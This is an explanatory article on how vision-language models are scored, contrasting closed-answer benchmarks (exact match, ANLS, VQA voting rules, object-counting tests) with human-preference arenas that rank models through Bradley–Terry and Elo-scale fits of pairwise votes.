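# Evaluating human-preference alignment in vision-language models

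## Two ways to score a model that answers questions about images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user might give it a scanned invoice and ask for the total, or a photograph of a fridge and ask for dinner ideas. Many papers call such a model a "multimodal large language model".

Researchers score these models in two main ways. They ask questions that have one short correct answer and count how many the model gets right, or they show people two full replies to the same question and ask which is better. Some developers publish both kinds of result. *Molmo2* (2026), a report on a family of open models that also handle video, gives accuracy at counting objects as well as a ranking based on people's choices between replies. Because the procedures are quite different, the two results may not measure the same quality.

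### The model and its training

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides the model into three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A connector, which Vo calls a "fusion or alignment mechanism", converts these vectors into a form the language model can use alongside words. The language model, the same kind that runs a text chatbot, then processes the image vectors and the question together and generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

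Training usually has three phases (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, 2025). In pre-training, the model learns from images paired with captions, so that it comes to represent a picture of a dog and the word "dog" similarly. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team at Alibaba first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts on roughly two trillion more (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model questions with good answers and adjust it to make those answers more likely. The Qwen team used about 1.2 million such examples, a third of them without any image.

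The last phase is preference training. Its raw material is pairs of replies to the same question, with a label for the one that a person (or another model) preferred. A common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which lowers this quantity over many pairs:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂) ] )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and rejected replies, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities from a frozen copy saved before training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that developers choose. When training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the model's probability doubles for the preferred reply and halves for the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, about 1.386, and the loss falls to about 0.626.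 The formula doesn't account for whether the preferred reply is true, so if the labeler picked a fluent reply with a wrong figure in it, training pushes the model towards replies like that.

Preference training reached vision-language models late. In 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that most of them still stopped after supervised fine-tuning. Earlier training phases are changing too. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes growing interest in "native" training, which introduces images while the language model is still learning language. This requires much more image-text data and carries some risk of unstable training. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (November 2026) uses this approach on 15.2 trillion tokens, though its developers took a ready-made image encoder from Qwen3-VL. Native training matters little for scoring, since the model still takes an image and a question and produces text.

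### One chart, two questions

*OmniAlign-V* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced about 200,000 training examples with richer questions and answers. It contrasts two questions about a chart of death rates from respiratory disease by age group. The older style of question is "What is the respiratory disease death rate for individuals aged 70+?" The paper's own question is how that rate compares with those of the other age groups, and what this might suggest.

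The older question comes from *InfographicVQA* (Mathew, Bagal and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 30,035 questions about 5,485 infographics. Most answers are words that appear in the image or the question. Apart from these, the team allowed only numbers, which kept the answers "short and unique". People who took the test matched a stored answer exactly 95.7% of the time, so there is rarely any doubt about which answers are right.

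When the correct answer is known, a program can score the reply, but scoring rules differ. If the answer is 312, exact match accepts only that string. Mathew and colleagues also use a softer measure, average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), to forgive small errors in reading text from an image. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn the reply into the correct answer, divides by the length of the longer string, and subtracts the result from 1. If half the characters or more would have to change, the score is zero. For ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) gives the original rule, which accepts a number within 5% of the true value but requires a text answer to match exactly.

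| Reply (correct answer: 312) | Exact match | ANLS | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 317 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 340 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the rate is 312 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a closed-answer benchmark, each question has one short correct answer (a word, a number, yes or no, a letter) that a program can check. The misread figure 317 gets zero, two thirds of a mark or a full mark, depending on the scoring rule. In the last row, a correct reply written as a complete sentence gets zero under all three rules. Testers commonly avoid this by telling the model what form its answer should take, but *Youtu-VL 2.0* points out that the score can then mix up understanding the image with following the instruction. These faults are tolerable because the test is inexpensive to run, gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

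The second question about the chart has no such answer. It is open-ended, meaning that many different replies can answer it well, as with a request to describe, explain or write something. One good reply might point out that the rate climbs steeply after 70 and attribute this to weaker lungs and years of accumulated illness. Another might give the figures for each group, warn that a chart of rates cannot establish a cause, and suggest vaccinating the oldest first. The two replies could have almost no sentences in common. A program could still look for the number 312, or for the claim that the oldest group has the highest rate, but string matching cannot determine whether the explanation is sensible, whether the warning was worth including, or whether the reader wanted two sentences or ten.

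Human-preference evaluation, the usual alternative to checking for a right answer, ranks models by asking people which of two replies is better. Each person sees replies from two models to the same image and question and chooses one. For *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), the report on an earlier generation of the Molmo models, researchers collected 15,000 pairs of images and questions and had about 870 people compare the replies. They then turned the choices into one strength score per model. This step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests. Because people are slow and expensive, many tests instead use another model, called a judge model, to compare the replies.

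A win in such a comparison shows only that someone preferred one reply to the other, and both replies may have misread the chart.

### What "alignment" means here

Human-preference alignment is the extent to which a model's replies are the ones people prefer. The word "alignment" has other meanings in the same literature, sometimes within a single paper. Yu and colleagues write about aligning image features with those of the language model when they describe pre-training. The Qwen team calls its connector-only stage "vision-language alignment", though that stage involves no human judgment.

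Writers on ethics use "alignment" more broadly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as possible targets of alignment. A vote between two replies is a revealed preference, meaning one that people show by choosing. According to the same work, such preferences can be misinformed or harmful, so a model that satisfies them perfectly may still serve people badly.

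Preference overlaps with accuracy and instruction following but is not the same as either. Accuracy is whether what the reply states is correct, and instruction following is whether the reply does what the user asked in content, length and format. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists instruction following and preference alignment as separate aims of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its replies. It defines preference alignment as helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style on open-ended questions, which makes accuracy one part of preference. But a user who asks for three sentences and gets five excellent ones may well vote for that reply, even though it breaks the instruction.

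Safety and helpfulness need separate scores because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing everything. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) scores each reply on both and counts it as a success only if it reaches 3 for safety and at least 2 for helpfulness.

Honesty may be the quality most at odds with winning votes. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 questions that the accompanying image cannot answer, such as why some elephants have gathered by the water. It defines honesty as recognizing and admitting that one cannot answer, and distinguishes this from avoiding hallucination, which means stating nothing about the image that the image does not show. Across 28 models, the average rate of declining to answer was 21.3%. This low rate exaggerates how often models try to answer such questions in ordinary use, because the benchmark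 kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. A more telling result is that Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct declined most often (55.3%) and scored lowest for helpfulness. One case is thin evidence, and the helpfulness scores came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but voters could plausibly react the same way to a reply that amounts to "the picture doesn't show that".

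Researchers often write "human values" when they have measured which replies are preferred. Zhao and colleagues present their test, MM-AlignBench, as a measure of alignment with human values. Its score is the share of 252 questions on which GPT-4o preferred a model's reply to one from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Developers of large models tend to be more careful. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of their published methods, found that most do not claim that their training objectives represent human values, although Qwen's team has written of "harmony with human values".

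In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early and influential paper on preference training for text models, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their labelers, about 40 contractors who mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. These labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A larger and more varied group would not necessarily resolve the disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that people define even truthfulness in conflicting ways and openly disagree about how human-like a model should be. "Human values" in a benchmark paper is best read as the preferences of the particular raters or judge model used.

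### Comparing two rankings

To find out whether people prefer the models that score well on closed-answer benchmarks, researchers rank a set of models by each measure and compute a rank correlation, usually Spearman's. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean one order is little help in predicting the other. The example below uses five invented models.

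| Model | Accuracy | Rank | Share of votes won | Rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1 | 52% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 81% | 2 | 66% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 78% | 3 | 58% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 74% | 4 | 31% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 65% | 5 | 40% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. When no two models tie, Spearman's correlation for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

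which here gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. (Tied models share the average of the ranks they would have filled, and the calculation then needs a slightly longer formula.) Only the order matters. Model A could lead B by three points of accuracy or by a tenth of a point and ρ would stay the same. Pearson's correlation, which some papers report instead, uses the scores themselves and comes to about 0.63 for these models.

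Kendall's version is easier to interpret. Five models make ten pairs, and accuracy and votes give the same order in all but three of them (A and B, A and C, and D and E). Kendall's correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The same data give 0.6 or 0.4 depending on the formula, so correlations from different papers are comparable only if they use the same one.

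A correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence when it comes from only five models. There are 120 ways to rank five models, and 21 of them give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high about one time in six. The choice of models matters just as much. Without D and E, which are weak by both measures, the correlation among the remaining three is −0.5. Accuracy separates the good models from the poor ones here, but it puts the best three in a misleading order, since voters ranked the most accurate of them last. Someone choosing between leading models is making that narrower comparison.

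According to *Molmo and PixMo*, academic benchmarks and human preferences broadly agreed in 2024, with one exception. Qwen2-VL, an earlier Alibaba model, did well on the benchmarks but comparatively poorly with people. Anyone who had picked it on its benchmark results would have overestimated how much users would like it.

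## Closed-answer accuracy: what counting and one-word questions measure

The academic benchmarks on which Qwen2-VL did well in 2024 were closed-answer tests. Molmo's developers used eleven of them, covering charts, documents, diagrams, photographs, mathematics and counting. The largest Qwen2-VL averaged 79.4%, second only to the largest Molmo model. The meaning of that average depends on how a program scored each reply and how much of the image a model had to use to answer correctly.

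### From reply to mark

Exact match breaks down when people would word the same answer differently. The builders of VQA v2.0, a set of 658,111 everyday questions about photographs, therefore collected ten people's answers to each question. A reply earns credit according to how many of the ten gave the same answer. *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016) gives the simple form of the rule:

mark = min(n / 3, 1)

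Here n is the number of people whose answer matches the model's, so three matches are enough for full marks. The version in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) leaves out each person's answer in turn, applies the rule to the other nine and averages the ten results. Suppose the question is "What is the man holding?" and five people wrote "phone", three "cell phone" and two "mobile".

| Reply | People who gave it | Simple rule | Averaged rule |
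|---|---|---|---|
| phone | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| cell phone | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| mobile | 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| smartphone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule can credit several wordings of an answer, provided that annotators used them, but it handles disagreement less well. In the original VQA dataset, more than three people answered "yes" and more than three answered "no" to over 13% of the yes/no questions, so either reply got full marks (*Visual Question Answering*, 2016). For 59% of "why" questions, no answer came from more than two people, so no reply could earn full marks, however good it was (*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, 2024).

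Multiple choice avoids the matching problem because the program only has to compare a letter. But random guessing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and the model can pick the correct answer from the options instead of having to produce it. Yes/no tests are the extreme case, since guessing scores 50% when the two answers are equally common. The best known is POPE, which tests for hallucinated objects with questions such as "Is there a baseball glove in the image?"

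For counting, the usual measure is exact accuracy, which is exact match applied to the number in the reply. As *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) spells out, an error of even one object makes the answer wrong. *Molmo2* adds a more forgiving measure for counting in videos, called close accuracy. An answer passes if

|predicted − true| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 + ⌊0.05 × true⌋

and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If a video shows 47 birds, 5% of 47 is 2.35, which rounds down to 2. Δ is then 3, and any answer from 44 to 50 passes. If there are only 6 birds, Δ is 1 and the program accepts 5, 6 or 7, which is proportionally much more generous.

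The scoring rule can greatly change the result. On one set of about 2,200 video questions, the 4-billion-parameter Molmo2 beat the Qwen3-VL model of the same size by 61.5% to 38.9% on exact counts. On close counts it led by 76.1% to 74.7%, because more than half of Qwen's wrong answers were near misses. *SITUATE* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which the best model got only 60% of counts right but had a relative error of 4–5%.

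Even measures of error size can rank models differently. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the smallest average miscount (4.4 objects, against 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.6 for GPT-5.4), but Claude had the lowest root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily. The right scoring rule depends on the purpose, since a pharmacist counting capsules needs an exact number, while an approximate one is enough for estimating a crowd.

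### Pointing before counting

Counting is a good example of an ability that closed-answer tests measure well. A counting test is cheap to run and repeatable, it isolates one skill, and tone, length and layout don't affect the score. Human votes would be a poor substitute, because a fluent reply that says "eight" looks as good as one that says "seven" to a voter who doesn't count the objects.

Two small sets of photographs have dominated this kind of testing. The developers of PaliGemma, a small Google model, made CountBenchQA by writing questions for an earlier collection called CountBench, in which the captions mention between two and ten objects. The Molmo team built PixMo-Count as a harder test (*Molmo and PixMo*). They ran an object detector over images from the web and, for each image, asked about the type of object the detector had found most often. People then checked 120 examples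 for every count from 2 to 10, which were split evenly into validation and test sets of 540 images each. Because every count is equally common, a model that always answers "five" gets only 11%. The method is biased toward objects that a detector can find with confidence.

The team used the validation set to test an idea about how models should count. Molmo can point to an object by writing its coordinates as text. The team trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on only pointing and counting data, varying what each version had to write.

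| What the model wrote | PixMo-Count (validation) | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Count only | 80.2% | 87.9% |
| A point on each object, then the count | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| The count, then the points | 77.6% | 81.5% |
| Points, which a program then counted | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Points in random places, then the count | 76.3% | 85.9% |

Pointing before counting raised PixMo-Count accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, or about 33 photographs. In the other rows, points in random places lowered accuracy, so the extra computation from writing more text doesn't seem to explain the gain. Learning more about objects from the pointing data doesn't seem to explain it either, because the version that counted first had the same data and did badly. That leaves the explanation that the model uses the points as a tally. The gain on CountBenchQA was only 1.5 percentage points, about seven photographs, and would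 be weak evidence by itself.

Later work has supported the finding for models trained to point. Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, trained four open models on synthetic images of one to nine objects and tested them on images of 10 to 18. InternVL3.5 got 45.5% of these right when trained to answer directly and 97.3% when trained to point first. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, did worse with pointing (19.4%) than without it (30.9%). But when a program counted the points the model had written, accuracy was 80.2%, so the model had usually found the objects and then reported the wrong total.

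When Alghisi and colleagues asked models to point without training them to do so, every model counted worse on the larger numbers, with InternVL3.5 falling from 46.8% to 24.4%. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) gave nine general-purpose models a tool that draws a numbered tag at the location the model specifies. The tool raised the scores of four models on photographs from PixMo-Count, but the gain was statistically reliable only for Qwen3-VL-32B, which went from 65.6% to 78.9%. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), however, concludes that leading models often match or beat specialist counting systems when they locate objects first. The controlled comparisons suggest that this benefit depends on whether the model can already point accurately. Gemini 3.7 Flash's tags were typically off by no more than 0.2% of the image's shorter side, while GPT-5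 mini's were off by about 4%, and GPT-5 mini lost 30 percentage points on images of dots when it used the tags.

The tags were more useful for diagnosis. In one photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite drew 24 tags, each on a different apple, and answered 24. An accuracy score would only mark the answer wrong, while the tags show that the model recognized apples and gave an answer that matched its tags, but skipped one apple. Skipping objects was the typical failure in crowded photographs, where the same model missed 38 of every 100 objects and double-counted about four.

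To test whether models used their tags to count or added them after guessing, Jia and colleagues removed one tag without telling the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84% of cases, and its final answer usually matched the tags it could see. GPT-5 mini replaced it only a third of the time, and its answers often didn't match its own tags. The tags are therefore a less reliable record of how models reached the number when those models point badly.

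### How well the best models count

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 59.6% on the PixMo-Count test set. *Molmo2*, published in January 2026, reports 90.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 88.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Molmo2, but only 67.2% for GPT-5 and 58.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By October, WeVisOne-VL, a model built to locate objects, had reached 89.6%.

Roboflow, a company that sells image-recognition tools, tests the newest general-purpose models in its *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026). The questions resemble workplace tasks, such as counting the capsules left in a blister pack. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 90.1%. Scores on single runs rise in steps of about 1.35 points, which fits a set of 74 images, so Claude's lead over GPT amounts to about two images. All three models count well on this test, but it is too small to show which is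 best.

These results hold for small numbers of objects. Jia and colleagues asked the same models to count objects in photographs from PixMo-Count and FSC-147, the latter a collection of more crowded scenes.

| Model | 2–10 objects | 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.9% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74.4% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 12% |

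With 61 to 80 objects, even the best accuracy fell to about 20%. Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) found much the same in *HoloCount*, which used computer-drawn symbols packed onto a blank canvas. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, giving the exact number 49% of the time and coming within 5% of it 79% of the time, so it often estimated well when it failed to count exactly. Most open models were exactly right less than 10% of the time. A counting score is therefore useful only if the number of objects is given, and a test that stops at ten doesn't show how well a model counts larger groups.

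### Marks for wording

A model can read a picture correctly and still be marked wrong. In Molmo's table of 2024 results, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 78.5% on VQA v2.0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.7%. On questions about charts, LLaVA scored 17.8% and Claude 90.8%. LLaVA probably did better on VQA v2.0 because its training included questions from that benchmark, which taught it to answer in the one or two words that the annotators used, rather than because it saw photographs better.

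Molmo's developers explicitly taught the model to match each dataset's answer format. ChartQA, for example, requires digits without commas, and DocVQA requires the exact words of the document. During training, the developers put a style tag such as "vqa2:" before questions from these datasets, so that the model would learn to give clipped answers only when the tag was present. They used the tags for most of the academic tests and left them out when people compared replies. This is a sensible fix, but it means that the accuracy and preference scores measure the same model answering in two different styles.

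According to *Molmo and PixMo*, the details of an evaluation can shift a score by around 10%, and developers often don't publish their prompts. The prompt can have an even larger effect. Jia and colleagues found that, on the same 90 photographs, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 58.9% when it had to reply with only a number and 76.7% when it could reason step by step. But on images of dots, reasoning cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 52% to 22%.

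It is also unclear which condition is fair. Someone who wants to know what a model can do might choose the condition with the best result, while a business that needs a quick answer from a cheap model would care about the other condition. Comparisons should at least use the same instructions for every model and report how much reasoning they allowed.

One way to fix the wording problem is to have a judge model decide whether a reply contains the right answer. Roboflow publishes this score alongside a strict one, which requires the reply to contain exactly one whole number, equal to the true count. For most models the two scores are identical or nearly so. But one model scored 79.3% with the judge and 35.1% under the strict rule because it tended to explain its answers. The strict score alone would make it look much worse at counting than it is.

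People can disagree about whether an answer is correct, though. In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), five people marked each model reply in a set to check automatic grading. Their agreement was 62 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some had been too lenient, but in other cases it was hard to say whether a reply deserved partial credit. A count is much easier to judge than an answer to "What is he doing?", so this repair works best where the question was already precise.

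The alternative is to keep the marking mechanical and improve it. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides fixed rules for extracting numbers from replies, which make the result repeatable and cost nothing to run. Such rules need care, because a program that took the first number it found would read "12 apples and 5 pears, so 17 in total" as 12.

### Right answers without a close look

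The opposite error is a correct answer from a model that didn't see what the question was about. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, looked for this in seven open models. In their first test, randomly deleting three quarters of the vectors that carry the image into the language model lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE by only about 3%. They acknowledge that this result alone proves little, because the image encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining vectors may still carry information about the missing parts.

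So they altered the photographs instead. They took POPE questions whose right answer was "yes" and covered or replaced the object named in each. The table shows how often three of the models still answered "yes".

| Photograph | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Object's pixels blacked out | 90% | 75% | 87% |
| Whole rectangle around it blacked out | 74% | 44% | 71% |
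| Unrelated object in its place | 35% | 27% | 63% |

The second row is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because blacking out a baseball glove leaves a glove-shaped hole on a player's hand, and a person might well say "yes" too. A black rectangle hides the outline but leaves the player and the field visible. The last row is the fairest test because the photograph now shows something else where the glove was, so the right answer is "no". The models changed their answers more often here, which means they use the object itself. But the best of them still gave the old answer over a quarter of the time, presumably because the rest of the scene suggested it.

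The models could not answer POPE's questions without seeing the image. With no image, six of the seven scored 50% or 51% and the other scored 57%, close to chance. Their success on the altered photographs came from a rough impression of the scene, which POPE's accuracy score doesn't distinguish from seeing the object.

A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice test that also draws on everyday knowledge, is more open to guessing from language. Random choice among its four options would score 25%, but the models scored between 38% and 51% without the image. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 90% with the image and 51% without it, so seeing the image added 39 points. Reporting only the 90% would overstate how much of the model's accuracy comes from vision.

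Lan and colleagues also offered "unknown" as a third answer to the yes/no questions. When noise made up 75% of the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%. Four of the others almost never did. Yet when there was no image at all, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B went back to firm answers and never chose "unknown". Adding the option therefore isn't enough to make a model abstain when it lacks the visual information to answer.

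VQA v2.0 was designed to reduce the effect of guessing, a problem test builders have long known about. It pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the picture and gives the same answer twice can't be right both times. Deng and colleagues go further by using images that contradict common knowledge, such as a lobster with one claw or a cat with three legs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on these, with 73.6%, while many older open models scored between 20% and 40%.

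Deng and colleagues also asked models to count things that were not in the image, where the right answer is zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 55.2%, while the far smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 96.4%. They suggest that training for detailed description makes strong models less likely to answer that nothing is there, but they did not test this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result when a different expectation pointed to the wrong answer, so no single trick question can establish that a model bases its answers on the image.

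A simpler check is to run the test with a blank image and treat the score as the share of questions that a model can guess, but this works badly for counting. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), models shown a blank image tended to answer "0", which accurately describes the image but was the correct answer to only 0.1% of the original questions. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 4.4%, compared with the 23% expected from random guessing. Because the model was not guessing, its score doesn't show how easily the questions can be guessed. Replacing the object, as Lan and colleagues did, takes more work but gives a result that is easier to interpret.

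### Leaked questions and full marks

Popular tests are public, and developers train models on enormous collections of web pages, so their training data may include the test questions and perhaps the answers. Alghisi and colleagues point out this risk in widely used counting datasets. They do not measure how much it has raised scores, and outsiders can rarely check because most developers keep their training data private.

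After setting aside the checked photographs, Molmo's developers trained their models on about 36,000 other images produced by the same procedure. This is normal practice, and nothing leaked, but training on the same kind of photograph and question probably explains some of Molmo-72B's lead over GPT-4o on PixMo-Count (85.2% to 59.6%).

The usual fix is to make new images. Alghisi and colleagues generated theirs with software that controls the type, color and position of every object, so the correct counts were certain and every count was equally common. But such images are less realistic. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly on all 50 dot images in Jia and colleagues' main comparison, some with as many as 60 dots, but scored only 52% on crowded photographs. Synthetic images can show that a model has learned a procedure, but they are much weaker evidence that it will work on a picture of a warehouse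 shelf, so Alghisi and colleagues also tested real photographs. On those, with no more objects than the models had trained on, pointing first still helped all four models, by about 3 to 12 percentage points.

Older tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach 100%. *Molmo2* reports a score of 96.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on CountBench. Deng and colleagues count 488 questions in the set, so the model missed about 19, and some of those may have wrong or debatable reference answers. A one-point lead amounts to about five questions. PixMo-Count, which its builders introduced as a harder alternative, will soon have the same problem, since the best models now score around 90% on it.

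Score differences reappear on harder questions. WeVisOne-VL scored 93.7% on PixMo-Count's validation set but 42.0% on MixCount, whose images contain several kinds of object. Rong and colleagues report scores by level of difficulty, so that high scores on easy questions don't obscure failures on hard ones. HoloCount splits its 2,480 questions into 20 types, and the best model averaged 76.9% across them.

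Counting questions often become harder when they add a second task. InternVL3.5-38B got 79.7% on HoloCount's plain counting questions but 35.0% when it had to say how many more there were of one thing than of another, which requires two correct counts and a subtraction. If each count were right 80% of the time and errors were independent, both would be right only 64% of the time. The remaining gap could come from bad subtraction, misreading the question, or harder pictures, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

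## How votes between two replies become a ranking

Most of the public evidence about which models' replies people prefer comes from arenas, websites where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The largest, Chatbot Arena, started with text and announced support for images in June 2024. LMSYS, the research group that ran it, reported in the announcement, *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024), that the site had collected 17,429 votes on image conversations in about two weeks.

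### From an image to a vote

Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *VisionArena*. Visitors don't need an account. If the first message includes an image, the site picks two vision-language models and shows their replies side by side. Otherwise it picks two text models. Visitors can ask follow-up questions, though conversations averaged only 1.3 turns. They can then vote for either reply, a tie or "both bad".

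A user of WildVision-Arena, a smaller site described in *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), uploaded a sudoku and asked for its first row as text, with 0 for each empty cell. The correct answer was 068402100. OpenAI's GPT-4V found all five digits but put the four zeros at the end, while Gemini Pro Vision gave the same five digits followed by four invented ones. A strict voter would choose "both bad", but another might reasonably vote for GPT-4V because its reply was closer, and that vote would count as a win in the ranking even though the answer was wrong.

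WildVision-Arena revealed the models' names only after the vote. In 102 days it collected 8,076 votes: 2,932 for the left reply, 2,839 for the right, 979 for a tie and 1,326 for "both bad". More than a quarter of the votes had no winner. The left reply won 50.8% of the rest, close enough to half to be chance.

### One strength per model

Each vote compares only two models, and some pairs may never meet. The Bradley–Terry model fills the gaps by giving every model a strength, β, and assuming that the chance of A's reply beating B's depends only on the difference between their strengths:

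P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

If two models have equal strengths, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. Chou and colleagues estimate the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. Each vote becomes a row with one column per model, containing +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that minimize the average cross-entropy, which for each vote is −log of the probability the formula gave the actual result. A win that the formula put at 90% contributes 0.11, and a win that it put at 10% contributes 2.30, so badly predicted votes have the most influence on the estimated strengths.

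Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A never meets C. The odds in each pairing are 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or in 69% of votes. If A and C did meet and A won only half the time, no three strengths could reproduce all the results, and the regression would only approximate them. A single ranking assumes that such conflicts are small.

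Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and add a constant. The result is an Elo-scale score, named after the chess rating system. A lead of D points then corresponds to

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In LMSYS's first table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4 Turbo by 42 points. That lead gives odds of 10^(42/400), or about 1.27 to 1, which is a 56% chance of winning. GPT-4o led Claude 3 Opus by 142 points, which gives odds of 2.26 to 1, or a 69% chance, so GPT-4o would still lose nearly a third of the time.

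| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 42 | 1.27 to 1 | 56% |
| 142 | 2.26 to 1 | 69% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Chess federations update Elo ratings after every game, by a constant K times the difference between the actual and the expected result. A player expected to win 64% of the time gains 0.36K for a win and loses 0.64K for a defeat. The final ratings depend on the order of the games, which makes little sense for models that don't change between votes. Lu and colleagues therefore fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, and kept only the Elo scale.

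Because the constant is arbitrary, only the gaps between scores are meaningful. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, for example, fixes one older text model at 1114 and measures all the others against it. GPT-4o scored 1235 on WildVision-Arena in May 2024 and 1226 in LMSYS's table a month later, but this doesn't mean it got worse. Two separate groups of voters gave it nearly the same lead over Claude 3 Opus, 135 points on WildVision-Arena and 142 on LMSYS's site.

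Ratings can fit the results of individual pairings less well. On WildVision-Arena, GPT-4o won 77% of its contests with GPT-4V, whereas the 103-point gap between their ratings predicts 64%. GPT-4o had taken part in only 434 contests in total by then, so the difference may be noise. It may also reflect how ties were treated, or GPT-4o may have had an advantage over GPT-4V in particular that one rating per model can't express.

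### Ties and margins of error

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. Lu and colleagues count every vote twice and split each tie into one win for each side, so a tie is worth half a win. If A wins 50 votes, B wins 30 and 20 are ties, A's share is 60% and its lead is 70 points. Dropping the ties would give A 50 wins out of 80 and a lead of 89 points. Counting ties narrows the gaps between models. It also means that a model's share is not always the percentage of votes it won, since a 56% share could be 50 wins, 12 ties and 38 losses.

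Chou and colleagues label "both bad" votes as a type of tie. If the regression treats them that way, two terrible replies have the same effect on the ranking as two excellent ones. A model could therefore lead the homework ranking and still fail often, since people chose "both bad" in 31% of contests over homework questions. The rate was 29% for contests involving code, but only 11% for those that asked for a caption.

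Chou and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the margin of error. They repeated the following step 100 times: draw a new set of votes at random from the collected ones, allowing repeats, and fit the models' strengths again. A model's score that varies widely between rounds depends heavily on which votes were collected.

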